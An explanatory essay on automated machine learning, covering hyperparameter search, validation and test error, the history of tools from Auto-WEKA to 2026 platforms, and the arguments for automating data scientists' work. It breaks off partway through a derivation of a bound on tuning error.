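# Automated machine learning: its goals, the case for automating data scientists' work, and the limits of automated tuning

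## What automated machine learning does

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that chooses, tunes and often combines prediction models for a given dataset. A prediction model is a rule that uses known facts about a case to estimate something unknown, and a machine-learning algorithm derives that rule from past examples. There are dozens of these algorithms. Most have settings that somebody has to choose, and no single algorithm does best on every dataset. These choices have traditionally fallen to data scientists, who turn a practical question into a data problem, build a model for it and judge the result. AutoML software makes the choices by training many candidate models, scoring each one on data not used to train it, and returning the best one or a blend of several.

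### One project from question to use

Suppose a phone company wants to know which customers are about to leave. In *AutoML to Date and Beyond*, Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues (2020) split this kind of project into seven steps, starting with formulating the task. A data scientist works with a domain expert, someone who knows the subject of the data but has little training in machine learning. Here, that might be a customer service manager. They have to define "leaving", since a customer may cancel a contract or simply stop making calls. They also have to decide how early a warning must come for a discount offer to work, and check whether the company has the records needed to produce it. Karmaker and colleagues describe this step as manual and often long, with mismatched expectations on both sides.

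Next the data scientist gathers and cleans the data, joining billing records to call logs and complaints and deciding how to handle missing values. Software helps with much of this. To label the data, the data scientist then picks a cut-off date, say 1 March, assembles what the company knew about each customer on that day, and marks whether each customer left or stayed during the next ninety days. People mostly do this by hand. If they include a column containing something the company learned only after 1 March, such as a final-bill code, the model will look excellent in development and fail in use.

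The next step is to turn the raw records into features, the columns the model uses to make predictions. A log of several thousand calls becomes columns such as "calls in the last thirty days" or "change in monthly spending since autumn". Open-source libraries now generate many such columns automatically, but they cannot account for events missing from the records, such as the company's price increase in January.

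Most AutoML systems start work only at this point, when a labelled table is ready. They train and tune models and compare alternatives, which make up two of the seven steps. Many also do some of the work of preparing the table. Auto-sklearn, which Feurer, Klein and colleagues described in *Efficient and Robust Automated Machine Learning* (2015), fills in missing values, rescales columns and can select or transform features before it fits a model. When the tool finishes, the data scientist interprets the findings and recommends what to do about them. Karmaker and colleagues call this arguably the most important part of the job, and people still do most of it without automation.

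The company then deploys the model, but its customers' behaviour keeps changing. For example, when a competitor cuts its prices, people who would have stayed last year now leave. Kedziora, Musial and Gabrys (2020), in *AutonoML*, therefore treat adaptation, which means retraining a model whose quality has dropped, as a separate stage after deployment. They find that most AutoML research concentrates on model development, with a little data engineering. Machine-learning agents, which are language models that write, run and revise the code for a whole modelling task, now attempt more of these stages. A conventional AutoML tool still needs somebody to supply a table of data, a column to predict and a measure of success.

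### Training, validation and test scores

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers inside it. If the model is a straight line, y = ax + b, training finds a and b. A hyperparameter is a setting that a person or program chooses before training starts, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a sequence of questions. A configuration is an algorithm with a value chosen for each of its hyperparameters.

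A model's score on its own training data is a poor guide to its quality, because a flexible model can memorise the answers. The simplest remedy is to hold out some of the rows, train the model on the rest, and score it on the held-out rows. When this score is used to choose among configurations, it is called a validation score. Tuning means trying many configurations and keeping the one with the best validation score.

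The score from a single holdout set depends on which rows happen to be in it. Cross-validation reduces that dependence. The software splits the data into k equal parts, called folds, and trains the model k times, each time leaving out a different fold and scoring the model on it. The validation score is the average of the k results. Every row is used for validation once, but each configuration requires k training runs.

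The test score comes from rows that were not used to train or choose the model, so it estimates how the finished model will do on new cases.

An invented example shows the difference. The phone company has records of 10,000 customers, of whom 1,000 left. A model that predicts "stays" for everybody is wrong about only 10% of them but is worthless. The data scientist therefore uses the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates among leavers and among stayers. Feurer and colleagues also used it for their comparisons. By this measure, the worthless model scores 50%. The data scientist sets aside 2,500 customers as test data, divides the other 7,500 into three folds, and has an AutoML tool try five configurations. Two of the algorithms in the table combine many trees. A random forest averages trees grown on random samples of the data, and gradient boosting adds trees one at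 a time, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.

| Configuration | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Logistic regression, light penalty | 27% | 25% | 26% | 26% |
| B. Decision tree, depth 4 | 29% | 30% | 28% | 29% |
| C. Random forest, 500 trees | 23% | 24% | 22% | 23% |
| D. Gradient boosting, learning rate 0.1 | 21% | 24% | 21% | 22% |
| E. Gradient boosting, learning rate 0.3 | 25% | 23% | 27% | 25% |

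The tool keeps configuration D, retrains it on all 7,500 customers and predicts for the 2,500 in the test set. The test error is 24%, which is the figure the company should plan with. D was selected partly because it suits the data and partly because it happened to do well on these particular folds, and that luck does not carry over to new customers. If the data scientist now also ran C and E on the test set and kept whichever did best there, the test set would become a second validation set, and the company would no longer have an unbiased estimate of the error.

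Real runs can show a much wider gap between validation and test error. In *Auto-WEKA*, Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012) tuned models on a dataset of German credit records, with 700 rows for training and 300 for testing. Their better search method typically reached a cross-validation error of 19.6%, against 22.5% for the best algorithm at its default settings. On the test rows, the tuned model got 28.3% wrong and the default one 27.3%. That one-point difference is only three rows and means little, but the tuned model's error rose almost nine points from validation to test, which is hard to dismiss. The search did best on the larger datasets in the study, which Thornton and colleagues attributed to a lower risk of overfitting when there is more data.

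### The problem as a formula

The five-row table is a tiny case of what Thornton and colleagues named the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation problem, or CASH. Later systems, Auto-sklearn among them, took over the formulation:

$$A^{*}_{\lambda^{*}} \in \underset{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\; \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} L\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

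Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of available algorithms and $A^{(j)}$ is one of them, such as gradient boosting. $\Lambda^{(j)}$ is the set of hyperparameter settings that this algorithm allows, and $\lambda$ is one such setting. $K$ is the number of folds, three in the example. For fold $i$, $D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}$ holds the rows left out and $D^{(i)}_{\text{train}}$ holds the rest. $L$ is the loss, the algorithm's error on the left-out rows after training on the others. The sum divided by $K$ is the average in the last column of the table. "Argmin" stands for the choice that makes this average smallest, and $A^{*}_{\lambda^{*}}$ is that choice, the algorithm $A^{*}$ with settings $\lambda^{*}$. The formula uses $\in$ instead of an equals sign because several configurations may tie.

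Choosing an algorithm and setting its hyperparameters are interdependent tasks, since an algorithm that performs worse than another at its default settings may perform better once tuned. Researchers had mostly treated the two tasks separately, but Thornton and colleagues combined them by treating the choice of algorithm as one more hyperparameter, at the root of a tree. Many of the hyperparameters below it are conditional. For example, the number of trees matters only if the algorithm chosen at the root is a random forest. Their system covered 39 classification algorithms and had 786 hyperparameters. Even if each took at most ten values, the number of configurations a tuner may try, which make up the search space, would exceed 10<sup>47</sup>.

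The formula specifies what the software optimises. The data, the labels and the loss come from elsewhere, so the software cannot change them. Feurer and colleagues define the AutoML problem more broadly, with a limit on computing time, and add the condition that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. This condition does not hold, for example, for a phone company whose competitor has just cut prices.

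The set $\mathcal{A}$ also limits what automated machine learning can produce. *An Extensive Experimental Evaluation of Automated Machine Learning Methods* (2020) points out that Auto-WEKA and Auto-sklearn can only combine what their underlying toolkits contain, and cannot construct a new algorithm. This can reduce accuracy. Auto-WEKA beat a basic version of Auto-sklearn on three of 21 datasets, and Feurer and colleagues found that more than half of Auto-WEKA's runs on those three had ended with a type of pruned tree that Auto-sklearn's toolkit lacked.

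### How the search works

Grid search, the oldest approach, tries every combination of a few values that the user lists for each hyperparameter. Three hyperparameters with ten values each give 1,000 configurations, and six give a million. Random search picks configurations at random, and the user can stop it at any time. It also works better when only some hyperparameters matter, because it tests more values of each one. Nine random trials test nine values of each hyperparameter, while nine trials on a three-by-three grid test only three.

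Even random search takes a lot of computing time. Thornton and colleagues ran it over grids for 27 algorithms, using an average of 400 processor-hours per dataset, and compared the results with cross-validating every algorithm at its default settings. Random search found a lower cross-validation error on 14 of 21 datasets and tied on the other seven. On the test data, it did better on nine datasets, tied on six and did worse on six, and most of its improvement in validation did not carry over.

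#### Bayesian optimisation

Grid and random search ignore what earlier trials have revealed. Bayesian optimisation uses those results to decide where to look next, in a loop:

1. Try a few configurations and record their errors.
2. Fit a surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts the error of any untried configuration and attaches a margin of uncertainty to the prediction.
3. Apply an acquisition rule, which converts prediction and uncertainty into one number for how much a trial would be worth, and pick the configuration with the highest number.
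4. Train and score that configuration for real.
5. Add the result to the record, update the surrogate and go back to step 3 until time runs out.

Auto-WEKA's acquisition rule was expected improvement. Write $c_{\min}$ for the lowest error so far, $\mu$ for the surrogate's predicted error and $\sigma$ for its uncertainty. If the surrogate's prediction has the shape of a bell curve, then

$$EI = \sigma\left[u\,\Phi(u) + \varphi(u)\right], \qquad u = \frac{c_{\min} - \mu}{\sigma},$$

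where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $u$ and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of $u$. Take the phone company's best error so far, 22%. For one untried configuration the surrogate predicts 21%, give or take 1 point. Then $u$ is 1 and the expected improvement is 1.08 points. For another it predicts 23%, give or take 5. Now $u$ is −0.2 and the expected improvement is 1.53 points. The tuner tries the second configuration, even though its predicted error is worse than the current best, because so little is known about it that it might turn out to be very good. The rule thus balances refining a good region against exploring an unfamiliar one.

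Auto-WEKA came with two versions of the loop, SMAC and TPE. SMAC uses a random forest as its surrogate and estimates uncertainty from how much the trees disagree. It also picks every second configuration at random, in case the surrogate is misleading. TPE separates the configurations tried so far into the best 15% and the rest, and looks for new candidates that resemble the first group and differ from the second. SMAC reached a lower cross-validation error than TPE on 19 of 21 datasets. With four parallel runs of 30 hours each, Auto-WEKA beat the 400-hour random search on 20 of 21 datasets in cross-validation. Its lead was smaller on test data, where it beat both random search and the default settings on 15 datasets, tied on three and lost on three.

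Bayesian optimisation is the best documented way to search a CASH space. *Auto-Sklearn 2.0* (2020) lists several others, including reinforcement learning and the kind of tree search used in game-playing programs.

#### Dropping weak candidates early

Much of the saving comes from discarding bad configurations early. In SMAC, a new configuration must beat the current best on one fold, then on the average of two, and so on. Suppose the random forest in the table, configuration C, is the current best. The decision tree has an error of 29% on the first fold against the forest's 23%, so SMAC discards it and avoids two training runs. Configuration D has a lower error than the forest on one fold (21% against 23%), on the average of two (22.5% against 23.5%) and on the average of all three, so it becomes the current best. SMAC can discard a configuration that does badly on one fold but might have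 had the better average, but the time saved allows many other trials.

Tools also cap the time that any single model may take. Auto-WEKA interrupted a classifier after 150 minutes and scored it in its unfinished state. Auto-sklearn's second version also uses a bandit strategy to divide its time, according to *Fraud Dataset Benchmark and Applications* (2022). The name comes from slot machines, because the strategy resembles a gambler who tries each of several machines a little and then spends more on those that pay.

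#### Learning from earlier datasets

Meta-learning imitates an experienced data scientist, who knows roughly where to start on a new table from having seen similar ones. Feurer and colleagues ran SMAC on each of 140 public datasets for 24 hours and stored the best configuration it found. They also computed 38 descriptive numbers for each dataset, such as its number of rows, features and classes. For a new table, Auto-sklearn computes the same numbers, finds the 25 closest stored datasets, and tries their configurations before starting the Bayesian search.

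To test this fairly, they treated each dataset in turn as new and let the tool draw only on the other 139. In one-hour runs, the version with meta-learning was far ahead from the first configuration it tried, though the version without it later caught up on some datasets. The main benefit of meta-learning is therefore speed, which matters most to users with little time.

#### Combining models

A search may train hundreds of models, and keeping only the best one is wasteful when several are nearly as good. Auto-sklearn combines models from the search into an ensemble, a group whose predictions it averages. Ensembles work best when the members are individually strong and make different mistakes. Auto-sklearn starts with an empty group and, in each of fifty rounds, adds whichever model most improves the group's validation score. It may pick the same model again, so a model picked in twenty rounds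 carries 40% of the weight. Feurer and colleagues tried two more elaborate ways of setting the weights, but both fitted the validation data too closely. Using an ensemble also avoids relying on a single model that may have scored best by luck. However, the phone company gets a weighted blend of models instead of a single tree that a manager could read.

#### Searching for network designs

Neural architecture search extends the idea to neural networks, whose structure involves many choices, such as how many layers to use, of what kind, and how to connect them. In ordinary tuning, a person fixes that structure and the software adjusts settings such as the learning rate. In architecture search, the software also proposes structures, trains them and uses the results to propose better ones. Karmaker and colleagues cite several groups that used reinforcement learning for this, with one system learning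 from the scores of earlier designs which designs to generate next. *Automated Machine Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, uses NASNet, an image-recognition network that Google researchers found in this way, as one of its three worked examples, along with Auto-sklearn. The principle is the same as in CASH, but each trial can require training a whole network, which takes a lot of computation. The method is useful mainly for images, sound and text, and much less for a table of phone customers.

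### From Auto-WEKA to the tools of 2026

Auto-WEKA appeared in 2012 and took its algorithms from WEKA, an open-source collection of machine-learning software. Auto-sklearn, built on the Python library scikit-learn, followed in 2015, and its second version came out in 2020. Commercial services already existed by 2015, when a paper by Feurer and colleagues named ten for machine-learning novices, including DataRobot, BigML and offerings from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. According to Flexera, the data-platform company Databricks entered the market in 2021. Its tool trains and tunes several algorithms and, according to Databricks, writes out the source code of every trial so that users can check and change it.

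Płoński and Płońska (2026), in *Open-source AutoML projects in 2026*, sort free tools by what they automate. They sell one of the tools, so their recommendations deserve some caution, but the classification is useful. AutoGluon, H2O AutoML and FLAML work mainly on tables and, as described above, train a range of models, tune them and often blend them. AutoGluon has also added tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on many tables. TPOT evolves whole sequences of processing steps by a procedure modelled on natural selection. Ludwig and AutoKeras deal with neural networks. The newest category is agents, such as AIDE ML and MLE-STAR. Auto-sklearn has had no official release since February 2023, and Płoński and Płońska recommend it only as a research baseline or for teams that already depend on it.

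Cloud companies have reorganized their AutoML products but have not abandoned them. In 2024, Google Cloud closed its first generation of AutoML products, including AutoML Tables, and moved their functions to a newer platform. In 2025, it shut down AutoML for text and video and directed those customers to its Gemini language models, but the newer platform's AutoML for tables is not on Google's list of retired features. Google renamed the platform in 2026, and RoboRhythms' *Google Retired Vertex AI for Agent Platform* (2026) describes AutoML as now a sub-feature of a product built around agents. Databricks removed AutoML from version 18.0 of its standard machine-learning environment, so users of that version must install it separately. Microsoft has moved its tool to a new software development kit, as its *Upgrade AutoML to SDK v2* explains.

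Amazon's cloud division, AWS, still directs new users to SageMaker Canvas, which AWS's *Automated ML, no-code, or low-code* presents as a way for analysts to prepare data, train a model and use it without programming. Classmethod's *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions* (2026) reports that the June 2026 service cuts do not affect Canvas, but that AWS set 30 July as the last date for new customers of the supporting tools SageMaker Clarify, which checks models for bias and explains their predictions, and Model Monitor, which watches models in use. Google is retiring its explanation service in March 2027 and suggests open-source libraries as a replacement. Analysts can still train models on these platforms with a few clicks, but explaining and monitoring those models increasingly requires tools that someone has to find and set up.

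## Why its makers wanted to automate data scientists' work

### What the first papers and workshops asked for

The researchers who built the first AutoML tools intended them for non-specialists. In the paper that introduced Auto-WEKA, Thornton and colleagues observed that more and more users of machine-learning software had no training in the field and needed something ready-made. Packages such as WEKA offered these users a long list of algorithms. Many picked one for its good reputation or because they liked the idea behind it, and left its settings at the defaults. The resulting model could be far worse than the best one available. Thornton and colleagues hoped that a program that chose both the algorithm and its settings would help.

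By 2014 the field had its own workshop at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The AutoML Workshop's *Call for Contributions* (2014) covered much more than tuning. The organisers, who included Auto-WEKA's co-author Frank Hutter, wanted methods that people could use without expert knowledge. Their topics included choosing the measure of success, acquiring new data, writing the final report and detecting when the data have shifted after deployment. They also included detecting data leakage, where the training or evaluation data contain information that will not be available when the model is used. Another topic was a "Turbo Tax for Machine Learning", a reference to the American program that takes people through a tax return question by question.

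When Feurer and colleagues introduced Auto-sklearn a year later, they cited the same demand from non-experts but defined a much smaller problem, which began with a finished table and ended with predictions. This definition excluded most of the workshop's list, but it let researchers compare rival tools on the same tables. Auto-sklearn won the first phase of a public competition run this way. Karmaker and colleagues suspect that researchers neglected steps such as formulating the task because these involve so much human interaction and because judging the results is largely subjective.

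In 2017, Google used the name AutoML for its work on neural architecture search. Le and Zoph (2017), in *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*, wrote that a typical ten-layer network has about 10<sup>10</sup> possible designs, and that GoogleNet, a well-known image-recognition network, took years of experiments to design. After thousands of rounds of search, their program produced networks about as accurate on two standard datasets as the best ones designed by human experts. Le and Zoph hoped non-experts would eventually be able to create networks for their own needs. The day their article was published, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented the project to developers as one answer to a shortage of machine-learning experts, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

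Google announced the commercial version, *Cloud AutoML*, in January 2018, saying that only a handful of businesses had the talent and budgets to make full use of machine learning. The new service would help "less-skilled engineers" build powerful systems and make experts more productive. Its first product trained image classifiers through a drag-and-drop interface, and Google promised a simple model in minutes and one ready for production in as little as a day. However, the customers Google quoted were not short of technical staff. One was a data scientist at Urban Outfitters, and another ran the conservation technology unit of the Zoological Society of London, which was working closely with Google's own machine-learning team. They mostly hoped to save the labour of tagging clothes and wild animals in photographs by hand, rather than the work of data scientists.

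### Four arguments and their premises

These documents contain four different arguments for automation. Each has its own premises, so one can fail while the others hold.

#### Specialists are scarce and costly

Google relied heavily on this argument. It depends on the assumptions that businesses want more models than the available specialists can build, that training more specialists will not close the gap soon, and that the software does the part of the specialists' work that is in short supply.

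The best-known estimate of the gap comes from McKinsey Global Institute's *Big data*, a report from 2011. It warned that by 2018 the United States could be short of 140,000 to 190,000 people with deep analytical skills. In August 2018 the networking site LinkedIn put the national shortage of people with data science skills at 151,717, as Towards Data Science's *LinkedIn Workforce Report* relates. That is within McKinsey's range, but the agreement may be partly luck, since "deep analytical skills" and LinkedIn's "data science skills" need not describe the same people. The gap had not grown steadily either. LinkedIn's data had shown a national surplus of these skills as recently as 2015, according to Changelog's *LinkedIn reports dramatically increasing shortage of data scientists across U.S.*. So the forecast was roughly right for its target year, but a shortage that can appear within three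 years may also disappear, and it is weak evidence for a permanent one. (A later section follows jobs and pay after 2018.)

The same McKinsey report predicted a shortage of 1.5 million managers and analysts able to use the results of data analysis in their decisions. This is eight to eleven times the predicted shortage of specialists. Software that selects models does little to reduce the shortage of managers and analysts.

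#### Tuning is repetitive, and machines search better

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said in FactorDaily's *If data is the new oil, Google wants to sell you the drilling tools* that the system might generate and train 15,000 or 20,000 models for a single problem. He compared this to what a human expert does when looking for a good model. The argument for automation holds only if trying and scoring models takes little judgement, there are too many candidates for a person to cover, and the validation score measures what the user wants.

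The first two claims are plausible for tuning in the narrow sense. The early evidence that machines search *better* than experts was weaker. Auto-WEKA was tested against default settings and simpler search programs, but not against a skilled person. Le and Zoph did compare their networks with experts' designs, and reported that they were on par. A program that matches an expert is still valuable to a company that does not have one.

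The benefit of a better search also depends on the work done before it. *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data* (2024) found that the choice of model mattered less once people had built features suited to the dataset. Some of the benefit of automatic model selection therefore comes from datasets for which nobody has built such features.

#### Domain experts know the problem best

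In an example from Karmaker and colleagues, a wind-power company wants to predict turbine failures from sensor readings. Only the company's engineers know what the readings mean, so a data scientist has to spend long hours with them before building a useful feature. The engineers then wait for results. If they could build the model themselves, they wouldn't have to explain the readings to a data scientist, and no information would be lost in the explanation. This argument depends on knowledge of turbines contributing more to a good model than knowledge of algorithms, and on the software giving engineers a way to put that knowledge in.

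Some evidence supports the first assumption. Karmaker and colleagues cite practitioners at Facebook who thought that the right set-up was often more important than the choice of algorithm, and that a few hours spent defining the goal could save weeks later. But this also counts against the tools, because a conventional AutoML system is used after somebody has made those decisions.

The second assumption was mostly false as late as 2024. *Position* (Lindauer, Karl and colleagues, 2024), which calls for more human-centred AutoML, described existing systems as too rigid to take in a domain expert's side goals, preferences among models or knowledge of the subject. Many could not handle data spread over several tables or measurements taken over time, and the turbine company has both. A later section covers experiments on whether non-specialists get good results from the tools anyway.

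#### Automatic search is more reproducible than habit

If people choose algorithms by reputation, as Thornton and colleagues observed, two analysts with the same data may choose differently, and neither may be able to give a reason that others could check. A program follows a written procedure that others can inspect and rerun. The argument for automation assumes that analysts really do choose by habit, and that rerunning the program gives much the same result.

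Automated tuning matters most in research. A scientist who carefully tunes a new algorithm but leaves its competitors at their default settings will make the new one look better than it is. Tuning all of them with the same program and the same budget removes that advantage. Lindauer and colleagues count such fair comparisons among the original aims of AutoML.

Automated searches don't always give the same result, though. Many pick some configurations at random and stop after a fixed time, so a faster computer or a different random seed can lead to a different model. In one comparison, Feurer and colleagues ran each tool ten times per dataset and reported medians. To reproduce a result exactly, a user generally has to fix the random seed, the software version and the number of trials. Even then, only the search is reproducible. A data scientist at the phone company may still use ninety days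 as the definition of "leaving" out of habit, because the last project did.

### Two goals and seven levels

Karmaker and colleagues distinguished two goals in these arguments. One is to make data scientists more efficient, and the other is to let domain experts use machine learning directly, adding their own knowledge where needed. To judge how far the tools had come, the researchers sorted them into seven levels by which steps of a project they automate.

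| Level | What the software does | Examples | What a domain expert can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; people code the algorithms themselves | Python, C++ | Nothing |
| 1 | Runs one ready-made algorithm | A decision-tree library | Nothing |
| 2 | Trains models and helps compare them, as separate operations | WEKA, scikit-learn | Nothing |
| 3 | Trains, tunes and compares models in a single search | Auto-WEKA, DataRobot, H2O | Nothing directly |
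| 4 | Also builds features | ML Bazaar, RapidMiner | A little, such as checking proposed features |
| 5 | Also labels the training examples | ComposeML with a Level 4 tool | Work with it comfortably |
| 6 | Also formulates the task and recommends what to do | None in 2020 | Use it alone |

Auto-WEKA, at Level 3, meets the first goal but not the second. A data scientist at the phone company who has prepared a table of customers can leave the search running overnight and do something else. The customer service manager, who is worried about losing customers, gains almost nothing, because the manager has only billing records and a call log. Somebody still has to turn these into a table with a cut-off date and a column showing who left.

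Thornton and colleagues built Auto-WEKA for non-experts, but they had different users in mind from Karmaker and colleagues. Thornton's non-expert already has a suitable table of data and does not know which algorithm to use, whereas Karmaker's domain expert has a question but no table. The makers of AutoML could therefore truthfully say that their tools served non-experts, even though most managers, doctors and engineers still needed a data scientist.

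None of the scale's levels includes data cleaning, although it is one of the seven steps in Karmaker's account of a project. A tool could therefore reach Level 6 and still need somebody to clean the data first.

#### What the top level would require

Karmaker and colleagues describe a prediction task by the outcome, the period over which the software measures it, and how far ahead it must be predicted. Using records of American flights from 2015, they showed how a program could assemble such tasks from the columns of a table. Examples include predicting each airline's longest flight delay and predicting which destination airport will have the most flights cancelled tomorrow because of bad weather.

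Generating tasks in this way is easy, and the number of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of columns and operations. Finding the few that an airline would care about is hard, because it requires knowing what the airline can change and what a delay costs it, and this information isn't in the flight records.

#### Gartner's forecasts

The research and advisory company Gartner (2017) predicted that software would automate more than 40% of data science tasks by 2020. It expected automation to raise productivity and bring in more "citizen data scientists", people who build predictive or similarly advanced models but whose main job is outside statistics and analytics. According to a news report on the forecast (Walsh, 2017), Gartner also expected citizen data scientists to produce a larger amount of advanced analysis than data scientists by 2019.

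The first prediction is hard to judge because the result depends on what counts as a task. Of the seven steps Karmaker lists, the best-known products (Level 3) automate two, or 29%, so the forecast failed for them. The broadest products (Level 4) automate three, or 43%, which narrowly meets the forecast. These percentages count steps and don't measure hours of work.

The second prediction looks wrong, though the evidence is indirect. Karmaker and colleagues placed well-known commercial tools such as DataRobot and H2O at a level that domain experts could not use directly. Four years later, Lindauer and colleagues cited several user studies in which AutoML had still not fully reached its intended users, even though AutoML packages together had more than 100,000 downloads a month. Neither group counted analyses, the subject of the forecast.

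### How much labour automatic tuning can save

Counting steps treats choosing a model as equal to cleaning a year of billing records. Hours give a better idea of the savings. Let $p$ be the share of a project's working time that goes into choosing and tuning models, and let software make that part $s$ times faster. Then

$$\frac{\text{new time}}{\text{old time}} = 1 - p + \frac{p}{s}.$$

If a project takes 100 hours and 20 of them go into model selection, a tool that makes this part ten times faster cuts the total to 82 hours. A tool that needs no human time cuts it to 80, so automating model selection can save at most 20% of the labour. With that saving, a team of ten could do the work of twelve and a half, which is useful but far from replacing data scientists. Halving the labour would require automating steps that make up at least half of it.

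The hours in the formula are hours of human work. A search that runs all night may delay a project while requiring little human effort, so replacing it with a faster search saves elapsed time but little labour.

The 20% is only an illustration. For a measurement, Robinson, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *RelBench*, recruited a data scientist with a Stanford master's degree and five years of experience in finance. RelBench is a public collection of databases and prediction tasks, such as forecasting which customers of the clothing company H&M will stop buying. The data scientist solved 15 tasks, under rules that kept the effort comparable:

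1. Explore the data, for at most four hours.
2. Think of useful features with pen and paper, for at most one hour.
3. Write the database queries that compute those features, with no time limit.
4. Convert the results into the right format and feed them to a ready-made script, which tuned and trained a gradient-boosting model automatically.

On average, a task took 12.3 hours and 878 lines of new code. The script did the tuning, so these are the hours that remain after tuning is automated. The first two steps could take at most five hours, so the data scientist must have spent at least 7.3 hours, about 60% of the time, writing queries and converting data. Hand tuning would have had to add another three hours per task to make up 20% of the total.

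Robinson and colleagues then tried to remove the remaining work with relational deep learning, which treats each row of a database as a point in a network and each link between tables as a connection. A neural network learns directly from the connected rows, so nobody has to build features. The method matched or beat the data scientist on 11 of the 15 tasks, though it did less well when the answer was a number than when it was a category. Human work fell from 12.3 hours to about half an hour per task.

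This is much stronger evidence for automating data scientists' work than any result on tuning, but it comes from a single data scientist. Several of the researchers also worked at Kumo.AI, a company that sells predictions from relational databases. They counted only the extra work for each new task, not the effort of building the reusable software. The tasks were already defined, and the 12.3 hours exclude meetings about what to predict and work on deployment. If those brought the total to 40 hours, the same method would save about 30% of the project's time.

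In the remaining half hour, people still wrote the code that computes the labels, which define what the model should predict. Each task required no other new code.

### Replacing specialists or assisting them

Some of the people who built AutoML now argue against trying to replace data scientists. Frank Hutter and Matthias Feurer, who worked on Auto-sklearn, co-wrote the 2024 position paper with Lindauer and others. They consider the goals of faster development and better research at least partly achieved, provided that "performance" means accurate predictions reached efficiently. They are less satisfied with what AutoML has done for domain experts, and blame much of this on tools that take one instruction and return one model.

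Their main argument is that data scientists often do not know all of a project's constraints at the start, and learn about them by discussing early results with domain experts. The phone company's manager may see the first model and only then mention that the call centre can reach just 200 customers a day. This limit changes which errors matter, but a tool that stops after one search cannot use the new information. Lindauer and colleagues want people to be able to inspect a search, redirect it and add what they know, while the software does the repetitive work. They acknowledge that this takes human time and expect the gains to make up for it, but that is still unproven.

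Hutter also co-wrote *Position* (Cong, Eisenschlos and colleagues, December 2025), which applies the idea to newer tools. The paper responds to "strong claims" that fully autonomous data science systems will emerge, and proposes systems in which human experts work with agents and tabular foundation models. Crisan, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) had gone further in *Towards a Human-Centered Approach for Automating Data Science*, arguing that even if full automation worked perfectly, people would still need to review its output and fit it into their decisions. Better software does not answer this objection, because the objection concerns who should be responsible for a decision.

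The arithmetic above is one argument for full automation. As long as one step needs a data scientist, that step limits the savings, and a company without a data scientist cannot complete it. Only a system that covers every step would give domain experts the independence that was a goal of the 2014 workshop. Robinson and colleagues also argue that over the previous fifteen years, AI researchers had repeatedly replaced hand-made solutions with systems that learn the whole task, and that feature building looked like the next case.

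Work in 2026 has strengthened that case. *RelAgent (2026)* uses language-model agents as data scientists on RelBench's tasks. The agents write database queries for features, then refine them over several rounds based on what they find, which is the kind of work that took up most of the human data scientist's time. *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen (2026)*, a paper from November, combines automatically generated queries with a pretrained model. In principle, this combination works in a new field without any knowledge of the subject. According to the paper, agents typically do need such knowledge, or good documentation of the database, and this extra information may inflate their scores through leakage or memorised answers. Kumo already advertises an agent that automates "the entire pipeline from raw tables to output".

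A pipeline that starts from raw tables still needs to be given a question. RelBench's tasks specify the outcome and the period in advance. Its H&M task counts customers as lost if they buy nothing in the next week. This works for a benchmark, but many loyal clothing customers go longer than a week without buying anything, and a company that sent all of them discounts would waste a lot of money. The software company Probabl writes in *The path toward Data Scientist Agents that enterprises can trust in production* that to its knowledge no agent yet handles a data science project from start to finish, and that agents are better at engineering than at methodology and statistical thinking, though such assessments go out of date quickly.

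An agent might also help define the question. It could interview the customer service manager, propose several definitions of "leaving" and show how many customers each one would flag. Karmaker and colleagues imagined much the same for Level 6, and Lindauer and colleagues also want domain experts to be able to state their goals through a natural interface. Such a system would replace the data scientist but still depend on a person, so the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. They differ mainly on whether that person needs a data scientist's training. A manager can easily tell that a week is too short a period for a phone contract, but would find it much harder to notice that the agent has used a column filled in only after customers left.

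Little direct evidence shows which arrangement works best. *Measuring Data Science Automation (2025)*, a survey of the research, found that most studies test either assistants that carry out a person's instructions or agents that work entirely alone. Few test the collaboration in between, which both position papers recommend.

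## What theory can and cannot guarantee about tuning

Tuning comes with one guarantee that needs no assumptions about the data. If the tool tries the default configuration, the configuration it keeps will have a validation score at least as good as the default's, because the tool keeps the one with the best score. This would be true even if every label were replaced with a coin toss. A search over 500 configurations would then almost certainly report an improvement on the default, although no model can predict a coin toss.

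The company cares about the true error, which is the error over an unlimited supply of new customers from the same source. A validation error is the true error plus some luck, so a search that keeps the lowest validation error selects for good luck as well as low true error.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, separate two things that can go wrong. Suppose that after ten trials the leading configuration has a validation error of 23% and a true error of 24%. After 200 trials a new leader has a validation error of 21% and a true error of 26%. The five-point gap between the new leader's two figures is what Schneider and colleagues call meta-overfitting, and it means that the company expects too much of its model. Overtuning is the two points by which the new leader is worse than the old one. It cannot occur without some gap between validation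 and true error, but a gap can exist without it, since a tuner uses validation errors only to rank configurations. If every configuration looked five points too good, the ranking would still be right. (The next section covers how often overtuning happens.)

### A bound for a fixed list of configurations

Theory can limit how far luck will mislead a search. Suppose that somebody fixes a list of $K$ configurations before looking at the validation data, and that the tool trains each one on separate rows. It then scores them all on $n$ validation cases, drawn independently from the same source as the future cases, with a loss between 0 and 1 for each case. For a single configuration, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

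$$P\left(\left|\text{validation error} - \text{true error}\right| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $K$ configurations there are $K$ chances of a misleading score, so the probability that at least one is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $K$ times as large. Setting that total equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

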